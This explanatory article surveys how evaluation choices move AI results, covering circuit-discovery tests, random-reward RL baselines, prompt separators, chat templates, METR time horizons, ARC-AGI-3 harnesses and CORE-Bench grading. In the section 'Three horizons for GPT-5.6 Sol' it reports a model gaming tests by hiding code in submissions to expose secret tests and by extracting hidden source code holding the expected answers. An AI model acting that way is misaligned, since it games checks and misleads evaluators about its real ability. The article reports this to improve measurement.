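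Researchers know the true circuit of some tiny models because they compile them from a written program instead of training them. One such model calculates the proportion of "x" characters so far, and uses one connection only to learn each token's position. Setting that connection to zero destroys the position information, so under this test the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing its value with the value from another prompt changes nothing, because positions are the same in every prompt, so this test excludes it. An earlier study took the circuit found by zeroing as the truth, but tested search methods that use values from another prompt, and the methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to define the circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

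So we may learn little about a circuit from a low score if the test requires something that the researchers who proposed the circuit never claimed. Most of these choices are defensible, and Miller and colleagues mainly ask researchers to report them precisely, but they think some have a right answer. For example, a circuit defined by connections and token positions should be tested at those connections and positions.

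Automatic search methods often ignore position and add up each connection's effects over the whole prompt. A connection that scores +100 at one token and −95 at another (invented values) totals 5, so it ranks below one that scores 2 at each of ten tokens and totals 20. Haklay and colleagues measured this effect on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. Preventing positive and negative scores from cancelling replaced 17.1% of the connections in the top 1%, while changing the sample of prompts replaced only 3.9%. When they kept positions separate, the circuits they found needed far fewer connections to match the model's behaviour.

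Later work has found more sources of variation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that the importance of a connection varies between prompts even when researchers patch it directly rather than use the usual fast approximation. Direct patching takes so much computation that this test covered only GPT-2 small and two tasks. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), different prompt templates activate distinct circuits, so researchers should search for circuits one template at a time. A search that mixes templates could return a combination of circuits that doesn't accurately describe the circuit for any one template.

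Circuits still carry real information. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the metric, the prompts, the method of disabling components and other choices, and found an instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. But it also found the circuits functionally uncorrelated, which is a problem for anyone who wants to describe what a circuit does.

Tokenisation can affect such results through the tokens the model has to predict. In *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) weakened either the early or the late layers of a model by blending their activations with an average. They compared the loss of accuracy on GSM8K mathematics solutions with the loss on Wikipedia text. Their score is positive when the early layers seem to matter more for mathematics, and it was positive for all five models they tested. They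 broke the result down by token type for three of the models.

| Model | All tokens | White space only | White space excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.025 | +0.518 | −0.025 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.043 | +0.822 | −0.033 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.042 | +0.716 | −0.013 |

The tokeniser writes the space before a number as a separate token, so white space makes up 8% to 10% of the tokens to predict in the mathematics solutions, compared with less than 3% in the Wikipedia text. Weakening the late layers made the models predict a space at 70% to 91% of positions in the mathematics solutions, whatever the correct token was. This raised their accuracy on spaces from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. The score subtracts the damage from weakening the late layers. That damage was negative here, so subtracting it made the early layers look important.

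The test was unusual because it scored the model on the token three places ahead instead of the next one. Li and colleagues found that the effect was most concentrated on white space in that setting, so ordinary next-token tests may be less affected. But the positive result appeared in every model they tried, so a researcher could easily have taken that agreement as confirmation.

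## Reinforcement-learning gains measured from a badly prompted baseline

Format can also distort comparisons of a model's mathematics scores before and after training. In spring 2025, several teams reported that language models got much better at mathematics after training on a single problem, or with rewards unrelated to the right answers. Critics replied that many of the starting scores were too low, so the training seemed to add ability the models already had.

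### Better mathematics from random rewards

The training method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO, the usual algorithm, compares each reward r with the others in its group:

advantage = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

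Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct rewards with worse ones when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
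|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (half of all answers) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the expected format | 13.8 |

The random and wrong-answer rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on the same test from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it on a single problem. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewarded a model for confidence in its own output, without checking whether the answer was right. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) used a similar measure of confidence.

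### The starting scores, measured again

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers of this kind, including these four. They compared the published starting scores with those in Qwen's official releases and in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, a re-evaluation by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025). They concluded that the real effect of the training is unclear in most of the papers because the starting scores are too low. Sometimes the trained model scored below the properly measured untrained one.

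The table applies their comparison to results on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues chose a suitable template and sampling settings for each model and used a parser that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions.

| Training | Model | Published start | Re-measured start | After training | Published gain | Gain over re-measured start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards (Shao) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
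| Random rewards (Shao) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Format rewards (Shao) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| One problem (Wang) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |
| Confidence (Prabhudesai) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.4 | 82.9 | 88.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

The last row comes from a revised version of the paper, and its starting score agrees with the re-measured one. That version still says the Math models' initial scores were "zero or near zero", which is probably left over from an earlier version with a much lower starting score.

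The last column is only a rough guide, because each figure is the difference between scores from two different evaluation setups. The better setup might have raised the trained models' scores too, though it is unlikely to have raised them by the full 15 points. The model trained on random rewards would then score about 86%, above the 82.9% of Qwen's instruction-tuned version. Determining the size of the gain would require testing the baseline and trained models under the same setup.

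The right starting score is also somewhat uncertain. Qwen's developers reported 55.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they used the full MATH test set, from which the MATH-500 problems are drawn. Two other training projects, Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, got about 64% on MATH-500, which supports the re-measured figure. Their results are useful because Prabhu was an author of both the critique and the re-evaluation.

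Two details of the one-problem study make its published gain larger. Wang and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps for up to 2,000 steps and reported the version with the best average on the test benchmarks, so the final score benefits from choosing among up to 100 versions. They also found that the untrained model scored 36.0% as downloaded but 39.6% after their training software had saved it, because of a difference in numerical precision. The trained versions went through the same software, but the published gain is measured from 36.0%.

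### How training can teach a format

Suppose a scoring program can read a final answer only if the model puts it in a box with the LaTeX command \boxed. Here is an invented group of eight answers to one problem:

| Answers | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 correct and boxed | 1 | +1 |
| 2 correct but not boxed | 0 | −1 |
| 2 wrong | 0 | −1 |

Training makes the two correct answers without a box less likely, just as if they were wrong, so the model learns to use the box. Suppose the model solves 70% of the problems both before and after training, but the program can read only 70% of its correct answers before and 97% after. Its score rises from 49% to 68% with no improvement in mathematics. Reliable formatting is useful, but a clearer prompt or a better parser might produce the same gain without training.

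Format rewards directly test this effect. Shao and colleagues gained 13.8 points by rewarding any boxed answer. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a similar reward as a control, and also tried random rewards. The last column averages the five benchmarks in their paper, three of which appear here.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GSM8K | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
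| None | 76.2 | 11.0 | 90.6 | 50.2 |
| Format reward | 77.4 | 15.6 | 91.3 | 52.8 |
| Random reward | 77.4 | 15.6 | 91.0 | 52.8 |
| Confidence reward | 82.3 | 27.0 | 91.1 | 57.7 |

Training with random rewards and training with format rewards gave scores within 0.4 points of each other on all five benchmarks. This suggests that this model learned little beyond the format from random rewards. Training with the confidence reward gave considerably higher scores, so format can't explain all of that gain.

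However, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on the test questions (without the answers) for every benchmark except GSM8K. On GSM8K, the confidence reward beat the format reward for only three of their six models. The advantage on the other benchmarks may therefore come partly from training on the test questions.

### What the criticised teams replied

Shao's team responded with *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, which reports that their training results hold across several prompts and that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is extremely sensitive to the prompt before training. Meaningless Latin placeholder text raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, and also outperformed the prompt from *A Sober Look*. Adding "Let's solve this using Python." raised the score by 15.0 points, and raised the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score by 24.2.

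The reply defends the observation that random rewards raise scores, but it also supports the critics' main point. A prompt of placeholder text raised scores nearly as much as training on random rewards did (21.4 points), without changing the model.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to in the argument over baselines. Shao and colleagues proposed that training brings out abilities the model already has, and never claimed that random rewards teach new mathematics. They also warned other researchers against testing new methods on Qwen models alone. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they say that such gains need not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

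Wang and colleagues also accept part of the criticism. They say in their revised paper that fixing the format may account for most of the improvement from some training problems and a large part of the gain from the full dataset, though they maintain that certain problems bring further gains. But they also trained the 1.5B model with no reward, using only a term in the training objective that encourages varied output, and its score rose by 27.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the 37.6-point gain.

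### When random rewards have a real effect

Updates from random rewards tend to strengthen whatever the model already does often, rather than cancel out, even though the rewards carry no information about the answer. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much credit an update gets for making a token more likely. With a hypothetical limit of a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never applies.

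Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw the same bias in a much simpler problem, a choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older algorithm, behaved as expected. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that random rewards with clipping mainly change how concentrated the model's choices are.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in Python code, even though it can't run the code. Before reinforcement learning, about 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers raised the share of answers containing code to about 90% or more.

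More frequent use of code explains only part of the gain if accuracy stays fixed for answers with code and for those without. With code in 90% of answers, the score would be 0.9 × 60.9 + 0.1 × 28.0 = 57.6%, a rise of about 8 points out of the observed 21. The calculation is crude, since the model may choose code for easier problems, but it suggests that formatting and other causes could explain the rest.

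Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised the MATH-500 test. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it completed the remaining text exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, whose problems were newer, Qwen completed none exactly.

Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards brought steady gains, random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that memorisation, rather than general mathematical strength, explains the earlier success of random rewards.

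Qwen2.5-Math-7B had clearly been trained on many MATH-500 problems, but the arithmetic experiment can't show that memorisation caused the whole effect. Long calculations with random numbers differ from competition problems in more than their novelty, and writing code that never runs, for example, may help less with them. AIME, an American school competition, allows a closer comparison because its format stays the same each year. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random and wrong-answer rewards each raised scores on the 2024 problems by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, which could not have been in the models' training data, rewards not based on the correct answer changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The smaller gains in 2025 are consistent with memorisation but don't prove it, since each year has only 30 problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's internal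 mechanisms and also attributes the effect to memorisation shortcuts.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested a broader set of these surprising claims, including training on one problem and training with inaccurate rewards. They measured a model's prior ability by pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. Many of the surprising results appeared only in models that already did well on the task. On harder tasks, models learned little from the unusual methods, while ordinary training with correct rewards still worked.

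### Which gains survived *A Sober Look*

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much the same model's scores can vary. They tested nine models on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023 (another competition set), changing one setting at a time, such as top_p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens.

| Setting | Largest swing, in points |
|---|---|
| Random seed, 20 runs | 15 on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC 2023 |
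| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 |
| top_p, from 0 to 1 | 8 |
| Computer cluster | 8 |
| Evaluation program, two models only | 4.5 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on sets this small. They say scores generally differ by 1 to 2 points between evaluation programs, but one model in their table scored 22.2% under one program and 17.7% under another. Short length limits also lowered scores by cutting off answers.

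They then re-tested published models under one standard setup. The table shows scores before and after reinforcement learning for five of them.

| Starting model | Trained version | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Open-RS1 | 84.9 → 85.1 | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 84.9 → 87.8 | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Oat-Zero-1.5B | 51.7 → 73.5 | 11.3 → 16.0 | 5.7 → 6.7 |
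| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero-7B | 64.3 → 79.4 | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open Reasoner Zero | 64.6 → 83.9 | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 |

R1-Distill-1.5B had already learned from reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Further reinforcement learning usually improved it only slightly, and the gains of 10 to 15 points the Open-RS developers had reported disappeared. DeepScaleR was the exception, with significant gains across the benchmarks.

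Models without that preparation gained much more, between 15 and 22 points on MATH-500. These are large gains, although Hochlehnert and colleagues' abstract calls the improvements from reinforcement learning "modest". Oat-Zero-1.5B reached 73.5%, almost the same score as Wang and colleagues' model after training on one problem. A gain of about 22 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is therefore plausible even when the baseline is measured properly.

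The MATH-500 gains of the two Oat-Zero models did not carry over to AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting to older tests. They also report that Qwen's own instruction-tuned models usually matched or beat the versions trained by reinforcement learning. They name Open Reasoner Zero as the one model that beat its instruction-tuned counterpart by large margins on every benchmark, but in their table it scores 31.6% on Minerva, below the counterpart's 34.9%.

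One of their own starting scores may be too low. On MATH-500, the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3% and the instruction-tuned version 57.5%. A gap that large suggests that the evaluation setup failed to elicit or parse many of the base model's answers, although instruction tuning may also have taught the model some mathematics.

### One character between worked examples

Even without training, researchers can mistake a prompt template that happens to score well for a better method. In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) tested 21 models on four text-classification datasets. They built templates from interchangeable parts, such as the label before the text and the separator between worked examples, which gave 216 templates for one dataset and 168 for each of the others.

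With a poor template, even strong models could do no better than guessing, and the best template for one model was often poor for another, even in the same family. Voronov and colleagues also re-tested two published methods for choosing worked examples and found that, averaged over templates, the methods often did worse than choosing examples at random. The original papers had each used a single, different template, so readers could not separate the method's effect from the template's. Voronov and colleagues propose averaging a model's predictions over several templates, which raised average accuracy and made results depend less on the choice of template.

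In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character between worked examples. They tried 30 separators, including commas, hashes and line breaks. The table shows the resulting range of scores on MMLU, a benchmark for which different harnesses already use different prompts.

| Model | Best score minus worst, in points |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.3 |
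| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 |

Su and colleagues could put any of the models they ranked in first place by choosing the separator. A larger model was no less sensitive to this choice. On a test of common sense, scores varied across separators by 40 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 29.1 points for the 8B version.

These ranges depend heavily on the worst separator. GPT-4o scored 78.59% with "@" and 32.97% with "?", but its average over all 30 separators was 69.30%, with a standard deviation of 8.80. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. It may have lowered the score by making every example seem to end in a question.

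The choice of separator affects ordinary evaluations less than the headline ranges suggest, because most separate examples with line breaks, which Su and colleagues found work well. Telling the model which separator the prompt uses also helped, raising Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MMLU score by 14.2 points.

### Faults in chat templates

A chat model expects special tokens around each message, and often a start-of-sequence token before the first one. The start token is easy to duplicate. Many chat templates write it into the text, and many tokenisers add it automatically, so code that applies the template and then tokenises the result can produce two. Here are the possible combinations:

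| Template writes a start token | Tokeniser adds one | Start tokens in the input |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| no | yes | 1 |
| no | no | 0 |

A programmer who notices the duplicate start token may stop the tokeniser from adding one automatically. This fixes the chat model's prompts, but if the same code also tests a base model with no chat template, the base model's prompts now have no start token, which makes the comparison unfair to the base model.

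A missing start token can greatly affect results. Llama-2 and two other models collapsed after ROME edits when the token was missing, but not when it was present. An extra or missing token also shifts every position that a probe counts from the start.

Chat markers can also lower the score of a base model, which has not learned to reply to them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template sharply reduced the MATH-500 accuracy of both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the template, its score rose towards what it had scored without the template before training, so much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the chat markers. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, by contrast, do worse without the template. Using the same template to compare a base model with its tuned version may therefore be unfair to one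 of them.

The system message, a general instruction placed before the user's first message, can differ between models in the same comparison. Shao and colleagues gave the Qwen2.5-Math models Qwen's official system message and gave the other models none. That message tells the model to put its final answer in a box, and the format reward checks for that box. The Llama and OLMo models did not improve under this reward, possibly because they had no instruction to use a box. If none of the answers in a group has one, every reward and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the reward.

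The different system messages can't explain the whole contrast between model families. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also had no system message, yet it improved under every reward except the random one. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score moved by 19.4 points when only the prompt changed, so the size of its advantage over the other families is uncertain until someone repeats the comparison with the same system message for every model.

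## Time horizons, ARC-AGI-3 and CORE-Bench: figures moved by scoring rules

A model's published result can change even when its prompts and answers stay the same, because the result also depends on how a program combines the outcomes of many tasks into one figure. Several well-known tests of AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, often with tools) show how large this effect can be.

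### The curve behind a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

A model rarely succeeds on exactly half of the tasks of any one length, so METR fits a curve to all its passes and failures:

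P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The program searches for the values of h and β that make the model's observed results most probable.

Until 3 March 2026, the program also subtracted a penalty of β² while it searched. Such penalties, known as regularisation, discourage extreme values. METR reports that this one unintentionally made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting the mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

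The slope affects the estimated 50% horizon, as an invented example shows. If a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks, its log-odds of success at that length are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds reach zero. If they fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles, they reach zero after 2.31 doublings, at 19.8 hours. If they fall by 0.8, they reach zero after 1.73 doublings, at 13.3 hours. The second row of the table gives the same calculation for a weak model.

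| Invented result | Horizon with a fall of 0.6 per doubling | Horizon with a fall of 0.8 per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, 80% success on 4-hour tasks | 19.8 hours | 13.3 hours |
| Weak model, 20% success on 4-minute tasks | 48 seconds | 72 seconds |

The directions agree with METR's account, in which the penalty tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. The penalty therefore exaggerated the growth in horizons from weak models to strong ones.

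The strong model in the example loses a third of its horizon, but no real model lost more than about a fifth. The example holds the success rate on four-hour tasks at 80%, whereas METR found that the penalty generally lowered 80% horizons too. For strong models, the shallow and steep curves must therefore have crossed somewhere between 80% and 50% success. Because that crossing is closer to 50% than in the example, a wrong slope changes the 50% horizon less.

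### Defensible choices that move the horizon further

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes after the correction. METR then refitted the curve with the data changed so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The horizon fell to about 9 hours, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. The formula predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

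METR warns that better results on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the formula has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit each end of the curve separately.

Counting only METR's private tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on five public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. These changes are larger than the change from the regularisation mistake, although none of them corrects a bug. METR says the results of reasonable choices generally fall within its confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

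Changing the tasks can also alter the apparent rate of progress. In January 2026, before the regularisation fix, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated some models' time horizons.

| Model | Old tasks, minutes | New tasks, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| GPT-5 divided by GPT-4 | 16 | 59 |

The ratio between the two models' time horizons nearly quadrupled, although neither model had changed. Across all the models METR compared since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes the revised horizons mainly to the new tasks and random variation, and to a lesser extent to new evaluation software.

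As part of the update, METR removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes one such fault in several METR tasks, which told the agent to reach a stated score when the grader required it to exceed that score. Models that followed the instructions failed and did worse than models that ignored the stated goal.

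### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, one set of runs produced three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

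| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon, hours | 95% confidence interval, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | not reported |

Sol is slightly behind Opus 4.6 under the first rule and far ahead under the other two. METR considers none of the three values robust and regards all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

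This is a dispute about what counts as success. Some of the cheating may have relied on bugs in the tasks, but the program that calculated the horizons could be working correctly in all three cases.

METR's standard rule, which counts a cheating attempt as a failure, is the easiest to defend. A model that copies a hidden answer has not shown that it can do the task, so the attempt shouldn't count as a success. The rule may be too harsh, because the model might have solved the task if it had found no way to cheat. Discarding the attempt would be fair only if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve, and doing so left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

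METR concluded from the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI supplied that Sol was not far beyond existing models. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also thinks the wording of the prompt and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even the 11.3-hour figure may depend partly on the prompt template.

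### ARC-AGI-3: a new baseline and a new leader

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores a model by how few actions it needs compared with a person:

level score = (min(1, h/a))²

where a is the model's number of actions and h is the human baseline. Later levels in a game count for more than earlier ones, and the final score is the average over all the games.

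When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the human baseline h was the second-lowest number of actions among ten human testers. A revision in April replaced this with the upper median, raised the cap on each level's score from 1 to 1.15, and added a cap for each game. The new baseline is easier to match. For example, if the second-best person needed 10 actions, the median person 16 and the model 40 (invented values), the model's level score rises from 6% to 16% for the same play.

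| Model | Launch score, March version | Launch score, April revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Gemini led under the first scoring rule and Opus 4.6 under the second. An easier baseline and a higher level cap cannot lower a score, so something else must have lowered GPT-5.4's, such as the game cap or a new run.

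The change of leader means little in practice, because Opus 4.6 leads by only 0.10 points. The test used 55 games, and the first level of a five-level game is worth one fifteenth of that game's score, or 0.12 points of the final score. The lead is therefore about the credit for solving one more first level as efficiently as a person.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

By September 2026, scores were high enough for the choice of evaluation harness to matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another.

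The two programs differ in what they keep between moves. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
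|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, because each is the best result for its harness. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort. Under the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. ARC Prize does not explain this result, but Astra may have written more of its working into the notes when it could not reason privately.

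OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that, with retained reasoning and condensed conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past that game's first level.

The foundation's original paper ruled out special harnesses for official scores, partly because some help only with games their designers have seen. One such harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, because its memory features are not specific to ARC-AGI-3.

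Both of Astra's scores are valid. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, while the Provider Adapter is better for estimating what Astra can do with its developer's own tools. ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels.

Readers can still wrongly compare scores from different harnesses. OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% in its launch announcement, and according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges making the same comparison. On the Standard harness alone, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, but the mixed comparison makes the gap 92 points.

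### CORE-Bench: from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42%, and that an Anthropic researcher then found several problems with the evaluation. The grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", some tasks were ambiguous, and others involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After these problems were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive scaffold (the program that gives the model tools and passes back their results), it scored 95%.

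Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench scores of 42% and 95% are both correct, but grading faults explain only about a third of the increase. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published by the benchmark's team in December 2025, reports that replacing the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Anthropic's Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%. Corrections to the grading then raised it to 95%.

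The rounding fault came from a sensible attempt to allow for random variation. The team had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval around the three results. If the runs gave 96.0, 96.1 and 96.2 (invented values), the usual formula would give an interval from about 95.6 to 96.6. But if a task gives the same result every time, the interval has no width, so the grader rejects a correctly rounded answer. Like the number-matching fault that Hugging Face found in DROP, this one penalised correct answers for their form.

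The team marked eight of Opus 4.5's rejected answers as correct after checking them by hand. It also removed one task because a dataset was no longer online. Its post does not list random tasks among the faults, so it does not confirm Anthropic's third explanation.

The task counts are also slightly inconsistent. The percentages on the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, imply 45 tasks, and Opus 4.5 passed 35 of them with Claude Code. Eight more passes and one fewer task would give 43 out of 44, or 97.7%. The published 95.5% is 42 out of 44, which fits the team's statement that two tasks still failed. The removed task may have counted as a pass before, but the post doesn't say so.

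Before any correction to the grading, the change of scaffold had already reordered the models.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |

Opus 4.1 went from first to last. Most of these results come from single runs, so small gaps could be due to chance, but Opus 4.5's 36-point gain is too large to dismiss as chance. The team does not know the cause, but suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but held back stronger ones.

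Few people noticed the grading faults when the best agents scored about 20%, because those agents rarely produced a correct answer for the grader to wrongly reject. As agents improved, the faulty tasks made up a larger share of the remaining failures.

The leaderboard shows a manually checked score only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code. Under automatic grading, it leads Sonnet 4.5 with the same scaffold by 16 points. Comparing its checked score of 95.5% with Sonnet's unchecked 62.2% makes the lead appear to be 33 points, but some of Sonnet's rejected answers may also have been correct.

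## How to detect these errors

CORE-Bench's team checked rejected answers by hand, which takes time. Quicker checks would have exposed many of the faults described so far, and a researcher can run the quickest of them on a handful of questions before starting a full evaluation.

Biderman and colleagues recommend two LM Evaluation Harness settings for such a trial: `--limit`, which runs only a few questions, and `--log_samples`, which saves each output with its score. A good sample includes the shortest and longest questions and any with an unusual format. For example, ARC has a single question with five options instead of four, and three of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval lack the example tests that the others have.

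### Print every token the code reads

```
for each item in the sample:
    ids = the token IDs that the code passes to the model
    for each position p that the code reads:
        print p and the tokens from p-3 to p+1, each in quotation marks
```

The check has to use the final token IDs, after the code has applied the template, padding and any truncation. Decoding each token separately shows where tokens begin and end, and printing them in quotation marks makes spaces and line breaks visible. Printing the neighbouring tokens too helps because a text search can find the right word in the wrong place, such as "Hartford" in the question instead of the answer.

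Counting how often the code reads each token extends the check to the whole dataset. If a probe should always read a full stop, but the count over 1,000 items is 870 full stops and 130 padding tokens (invented figures), the code has a padding error. When the code reads probabilities, it should also print the five most probable next tokens. If the most probable token is a colon instead of an answer letter, the code is reading one row too early.

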